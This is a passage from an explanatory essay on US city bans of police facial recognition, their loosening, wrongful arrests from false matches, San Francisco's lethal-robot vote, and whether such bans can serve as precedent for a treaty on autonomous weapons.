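The totals for both cities are minimums, since investigators rarely mention facial recognition in their reports. They treat a match as a lead rather than evidence, so in most places prosecutors don't have to tell the defendant about it. San Francisco's five cases came to light because the ordinance requires police to report each year on the surveillance technology they use. Austin's came to light through public records requests and anonymous sources.

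Even so, five known searches in about four years is very few for the police force of a large city, and each one required help from someone outside the force. The ban probably reduced the use of facial recognition in San Francisco considerably. How much is unclear, because there appears to be no published study of how any city's ban affected crime, arrests or the number of searches. Such a study would be difficult because San Francisco's ban took effect eight months before the pandemic disrupted both crime and policing, and Austin adopted its ban alongside other police reforms.

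### Loosening and repeal

Some governments openly relaxed their bans. Starting in July 2021, Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition unless the legislature specifically authorized it. A year later, a new law let them use it again, with conditions on accuracy and on how much weight a match could carry.

New Orleans banned police use in December 2020 but loosened the ban in July 2022, when the council allowed searches for suspects in violent crimes. In May 2025, the Washington Post revealed that a private non-profit, Project NOLA, had been running live facial recognition on its own camera network and sending alerts to officers' phones. This was much more intrusive than searching for one suspect's photo, and it appeared to break even the loosened law. The police superintendent had suspended the alerts shortly before the story appeared. Police can easily get around a law that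 covers only government cameras if a private group owns the cameras and gives them the results.

San Francisco's voters weakened a different part of their law in March 2024, when they passed Proposition E. It lets the police use a new surveillance tool for up to a year before they submit a policy for it, and keep using it after that unless the supervisors pass an ordinance against the policy. Under the old rule, the police could not use a tool until the supervisors approved it. The measure also lets the city exempt police cameras and drones from the approval process altogether.

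Proposition E did not change the facial recognition ban, which applies "notwithstanding" everything else in the chapter. The approval process was already struggling. Peskin's draft gave departments 120 days to propose policies for tools they already owned, but in 2024 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors was still passing legislation about existing tools that lacked an approved policy. The ban, which the supervisors hardly discussed in 2019, has lasted better than the approval process they worried about, because a ban doesn't need a committee to keep reviewing policies.

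### Wrongful arrests

The best-documented harm from police facial recognition is the arrest of innocent people. In May 2024 MacMillan counted at least seven such people in the United States, six of them Black. By June 2026 the known total was 15, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). Some of the added cases may be older arrests that became known only after May 2024.

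The man in the title is Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers. Police arrested him in August 2024 and accused him of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. A sheriff's employee had run grainy surveillance photos through facial recognition software, which returned Dillon as a possible match. A restaurant worker then picked his photo out of a line-up, and police used the two identifications to get a warrant. According to the ACLU, which represents him, police did not tell the court that another worker had described the suspect as a regular customer, or that a search of licence-plate readers had not found Dillon's car near the restaurant. The prosecutor later dropped the charges.

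Dillon's case suggests that a false match can do harm even if a person checks it. When the software picks the wrong person, it tends to pick someone who looks like the right one. If police then put that lookalike in a line-up among random faces, a witness is likely to choose the same wrong person, which seems to confirm the match. A proper check needs evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, such as where the suspect was at the time.

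Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. His lawsuit says that department policy treated a facial recognition match only as a lead, but that the detective relied on it anyway. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit and held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge also denied the detective immunity at this stage. Officers may worry more about being sued personally than about anything in San Francisco's ordinance, which allows suits only against the city.

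The ACLU's list of states where police have wrongfully arrested someone after a false match is only weak evidence that city bans prevent such arrests. The list names ten states and does not include California, Massachusetts, Oregon or Texas, where San Francisco, Boston, Portland and Austin have bans. But most states without any city bans are missing too, and so is Kentucky, which suggests that the list is incomplete. With only 15 known cases in the whole country, a city could also easily have none by luck.

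### Bills on private and federal use

City bans leave out two large groups of users, businesses and landlords. In New York, where Amnesty began its Ban the Scan campaign, city council members have proposed bills to stop businesses from using biometric recognition on their customers and landlords from using it on tenants. The bill on businesses would bring New York closer to Portland's approach.

Cities cannot forbid federal officers to use facial recognition, and this gap has become more pressing now that immigration agents carry the technology on their phones. In February 2026 four Democrats in Congress proposed a bill that would ban its use by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and require both agencies to delete the biometric data they had collected (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE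 and CBP Use*, 2026).

A broader bill followed on 25 September, when Jayapal and four other Democrats reintroduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. According to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026), it would stop all federal agencies from using systems that identify people by face, voice or gait until Congress passed a law allowing it. Courts could not admit information collected in violation of the act, and people whose data an agency had used unlawfully could sue. These remedies are much stronger than San Francisco's, and the rule on evidence would give investigators a practical reason to obey.

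The bill would also require states and cities to adopt similar moratoriums to receive some federal grants, including money for law enforcement. If that worked, police in Austin would have fewer neighbouring departments to ask for facial recognition searches. The bill's sponsors will have to introduce it yet again if it doesn't pass both houses before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

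## Whether city bans are a precedent for banning weapons that target people

Someone who calls the city bans a precedent for a weapons treaty might mean that treaty drafters should copy the text of the ordinances, that the bans prove it is politically possible for a government to refuse a useful technology, or that each ban makes the next one easier by changing what people expect of governments. The bans are not a legal precedent, because a San Francisco ordinance has no force in international law.

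These claims assume that governments are sometimes willing to give up a tool they could use, that lawmakers can define that tool, and that a ban will hold even when the people it binds still want the tool. The claim that city bans can change expectations elsewhere also assumes that local rules tend to lead to wider ones.

### San Francisco's vote on lethal police robots

San Francisco came closest to the campaign's subject in late 2022, when its supervisors voted on whether police could use robots to kill people. A new state law, AB 481, required police departments to list their military-style equipment and get elected officials to approve a policy for using it. According to the ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate*, the police department's earliest draft did not specify how officers could use robots, so it did not rule out lethal force.

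The version the supervisors approved on 29 November allowed lethal force only when members of the public were in imminent danger of death and officers either could not stop the threat in other ways or had concluded that they would not be able to. One of three senior officers had to authorise it.

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 257-22* (2022) describes these robots as "unmanned, remotely piloted" vehicles. The police had no plans to fit them with guns but wanted the option of sending one carrying explosives towards an armed suspect, as police in Dallas had done in 2016 to kill a gunman. A person would have chosen the suspect, steered the robot and set off the charge, so the robots were not autonomous weapons and the campaign's treaty would not cover them.

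After a week of protests, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors reversed itself on 6 December. Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022), an Associated Press story, called the vote unanimous, while EFF reported 8 to 3. Both are right because the board voted separately on the robot ban and on the equipment policy that contained it, as its *Meeting Minutes* (2022) record.

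| Date (2022) | What the supervisors voted on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29 November | Equipment policy allowing lethal robots in extreme cases | 8–3 for |
| 6 December | Amendment forbidding robots as "a deadly force option" | 8–3 for |
| 6 December | Equipment policy including the ban | 11–0 for |
| 13 December | Final passage of the same policy | 10–1 for |

Five supervisors switched sides, including Aaron Peskin and Gordon Mar. Peskin, who sponsored the facial recognition ban, had brought the motion on robots in November and now moved to forbid their lethal use. Mar had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities, according to Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022).

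The vote shows that a government can refuse a weapon its own police have asked for. But San Francisco gave up very little. American police had rarely used robots against suspects, and the city's officers kept their guns and could still send robots to inspect dangerous scenes or remove bombs. An army that gave up autonomous weapons would lose much more, because they can continue an attack when the enemy jams the radio link that a remotely piloted drone depends on.

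States have sometimes renounced weapons too, even before using them. In 1995 CCW members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. Human Rights Watch cites this ban in a report on precedents for the treaty, which it wrote while coordinating the campaign. It concedes that blinding lasers are a narrower class than autonomous weapons. Armies also kept lasers for use against equipment, and they had plenty of other ways to stop a soldier. Like the robot vote, the laser ban is good evidence that governments will renounce weapons they can easily do without.

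### Naming a technology or a function

San Francisco's facial recognition ban named a technology, and as a result it outlawed the city government's own iPhones. A treaty that banned weapons with particular sensors would also cover too much, on a larger scale, because the heat sensor that finds a person can also find a tank. It would also go out of date as manufacturers switched to other sensors. Human Rights Watch therefore wants the treaty's general obligation to regulate conduct, specifically the use of force, so that it covers technologies nobody has foreseen.

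According to Stop Killer Robots, Tidball-Binz recommended two prohibitions to the Human Rights Council in 2024. The first names facial recognition, and the second covers anti-personnel weapons in general.

The prohibition on facial recognition resembles a city ban. It applies to a specific component, which an inspector with access to the software could look for. But it would not cover a weapon that recognises people by their walk, follows their phones, or fires at anything warm. The prohibition on anti-personnel weapons covers all of these.

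If states accepted the broader prohibition, the narrower one would add little. It would mainly extend the ban to weapons that use facial recognition for something other than choosing human targets, such as to avoid firing on friendly soldiers, and it's unclear why anyone would want to forbid that. The narrower prohibition makes more sense as a fallback if states reject the broader one.

Defining a weapon by its function also causes difficulties. A drone that attacks vehicles could attack people after a software change. Caribbean governments addressed this in their 2023 declaration by covering weapons "designed or employed to apply force against persons". The word "employed" covers the altered drone, but only after someone has used it. The definition also protects a soldier on foot from an autonomous weapon but not the same soldier in a truck, which is hard to reconcile with an argument based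 on dignity.

Diplomats still disagree over basic terms. *Targeting people* (2019), by the British disarmament group Article 36, notes that the word "lethal" in the title of the CCW talks raised the question of whether the talks covered only weapons aimed at people. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (January 2026) asked states to delete the word. It also warned that "identify", another term in the draft, could narrow the definition. For example, a government could claim that a gun triggered by body heat doesn't identify anyone.

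The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty is a better model for treaty drafters than any city ordinance. It defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". This definition comes very close to describing an anti-personnel autonomous weapon, and it works for any kind of trigger. It excludes anti-vehicle mines. It also excludes mines that a soldier detonates by remote control because, as Human Rights Watch explains, the soldier can decide whom to attack and when. By the same reasoning, San Francisco's police robots would have been legal.

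### Whether armies would keep to a ban

City police answer to courts, elected officials and public-records law. Despite this oversight, officers in San Francisco and Austin got around their facial recognition bans by going through other agencies, and journalists took years to find out. An army at war keeps its methods secret, faces an enemy that may have no such ban, and answers to no authority above its own government.

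Checking compliance with a ban would be difficult. A buried mine is evidence that someone laid it, but an autonomous strike can leave the same crater as one that a human operator approved. The difference may lie entirely in the software, which a government could change the day after an inspection. A treaty could require armies to keep sealed records of who approved each strike and to open them after a complaint, but governments are reluctant to hand over records of their military operations, and a government that cheats could falsify its records.

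A ban could still be useful. The Mine Ban Treaty relies largely on members' own reports and on outside monitors, not on routine inspections. Widespread use of autonomous weapons would also be hard to hide, because armies recover crashed enemy drones and take them apart. Secret preparations and occasional use would be much harder to detect, though.

Armies could also get around a ban by borrowing the weapon, much as San Francisco officers had others run forbidden facial recognition searches for them. The city's robot rules are stricter about borrowing than its facial recognition ban, because under AB 481 police need the supervisors' approval to borrow listed equipment or to work with another police force that uses it in the city. Older disarmament treaties similarly forbid members to acquire or transfer the banned weapon or to help anyone else use it. Human Rights Watch's outline for a treaty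 on autonomous weapons mentions only development, production and use, so drafters would need to extend it to cover borrowing.

Military alliances would make that harder. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions lets members fight alongside countries that still use the weapons, but members may not "expressly request" the use of cluster munitions when they alone control the choice of munitions. San Francisco similarly distinguished between asking for a face match and receiving one by accident. If the United States stayed outside a treaty on autonomous weapons, NATO allies that joined would constantly have to work out whether they were requesting the use of those weapons or only fighting alongside a country that used them.

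The most relevant test of whether governments keep such promises under threat is the Mine Ban Treaty, which five countries decided to leave, all citing the danger from Russia. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, and the departures of Finland and Poland were due to take effect on 10 January and 20 February 2026, according to the demining charity MAG. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Finland planned to start training conscripts to use anti-personnel mines in 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted*.

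These countries had joined the mine ban treaty deliberately. According to Delval and Rogers's *Legality and Reality* (2026), Lithuania ratified it in 2003, Estonia and Latvia joined over the next two years, and Finland and Poland followed in 2012. War seemed unlikely when they gave up mines, and they wanted them back once that changed.

The landmine treaty requires six months' notice to withdraw and does not let a member leave during an armed conflict, but an army can still violate it. The Arms Control Association's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* notes that in 2022 Human Rights Watch accused Ukraine, a member, of scattering mines by rocket.

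On the other hand, the treaty had 166 members before the withdrawals, and most of them do not border Russia. The five that left also gave notice and left openly, which is better than secretly breaking the rules. But Russia's neighbours would face the same pressure under a treaty on autonomous weapons, and they may well come to value autonomous drones more than mines.

### From cities to the European Union

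The European Union has gone further than the US Congress in restricting facial recognition. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions. Police may still use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

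A member state must pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions. A court or independent authority must then approve each use, although in an emergency police can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours. San Francisco forbids searches of recorded footage, but the EU prohibition does not cover them. The EU's rule is therefore much weaker than San Francisco's, but it applies in most of its 27 member states. It does not bind Denmark, and Ireland has a partial exemption.

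The EU based its rules on police use of facial recognition on its own powers over data protection, and the similar timing doesn't show that the American city bans led to them. The European Parliament voted in 2023 for a ban with no exceptions, but national governments insisted on some. The rule became weaker as it spread to more countries, and anyone hoping to turn local bans into a global one should expect the same.

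The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EU law therefore requires police to get permission before scanning a crowd for one face, but does not require the same of an army building a face-recognising drone. According to the Act's preamble, military uses are excluded because international law is a more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. That reasoning supports the campaign's view that the subject needs a treaty, but the exclusion also means that Europe's limits on facial recognition will not develop into limits on weapons by themselves.

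Belgium's weapons bans are a better example of a domestic rule that later became international. It banned anti-personnel mines in 1995, two years before the Mine Ban Treaty, and cluster munitions in 2006, two years before states adopted the convention on them. A national government can ban a weapon at home and then argue for the same rule in treaty negotiations, where city councils have no seat. Belgium was also among the seven countries that led the push for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

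### Treaties without the major powers

Governments that oppose a ban argue that existing law is enough. The laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians and attacks that would cause them excessive harm, whatever the weapon, so an autonomous weapon that can't obey those rules is illegal to use. They add that if a weapon can obey the rules, perhaps better than soldiers do, banning it would lead to more deaths. The United States submitted a paper to the CCW in 2018 on the "humanitarian benefits" of the technology, and Russia followed in 2019 with one on its opportunities and limitations, as Human Rights Watch (2019) complained. In 2023 the United States proposed a non-binding declaration on military AI instead of a treaty.

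The *Joint call* issued in 2023 by the heads of the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross replies that without a specific agreement, states can disagree about how the general rules apply to these weapons. In August 2026 the two repeated their call for prohibitions on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

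The city bans help to explain what a specific rule adds to general law. The US Constitution already limits what police may do with a face match, but courts usually apply those limits only after a wrongful arrest, while San Francisco's ban forbids the search that could lead to one. The ban also prevents searches that would have found the right person. Governments that expect autonomous weapons to make fewer mistakes than soldiers believe a treaty ban would likewise prevent beneficial uses, and the city bans provide no evidence about whether that expectation is correct.

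Voluntary restraint would avoid that drawback but is easy to abandon. In February 2025 Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons.

The campaign's allies do not expect every military power to join a treaty. Human Rights Watch argues that a clear prohibition creates a stigma that influences even states and armed groups outside it. The evidence for this is mixed. China, Russia and the United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and in 2024 the United States agreed to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine even though Ukraine was a member. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. That treaty is good evidence that a majority of states can adopt a ban over the objections of the major powers, but it has not led to the dismantling of any warheads.

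These treaties are more useful as a guide to procedure. In 2006 a CCW review conference failed to agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, so Norway invited willing governments to Oslo, and they finished a treaty in 2008. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) predicted that the CCW was unlikely to agree to negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons. This was nearly right, as the November 2026 conference agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be binding. The seven countries that wanted more could now invite willing governments to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as Norway did.

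A treaty without the major powers would do the most good in policing. Human Rights Watch's proposed treaty would cover law enforcement as well as war, and a government does not need Russia's agreement to stop its police from using autonomous weapons on protesters. Police have no enemy army to keep up with, so the objection that a ban would give rivals an advantage mostly does not apply. For this part of the treaty, San Francisco's robot vote is a reasonable precedent, even though the city's robots had human operators.
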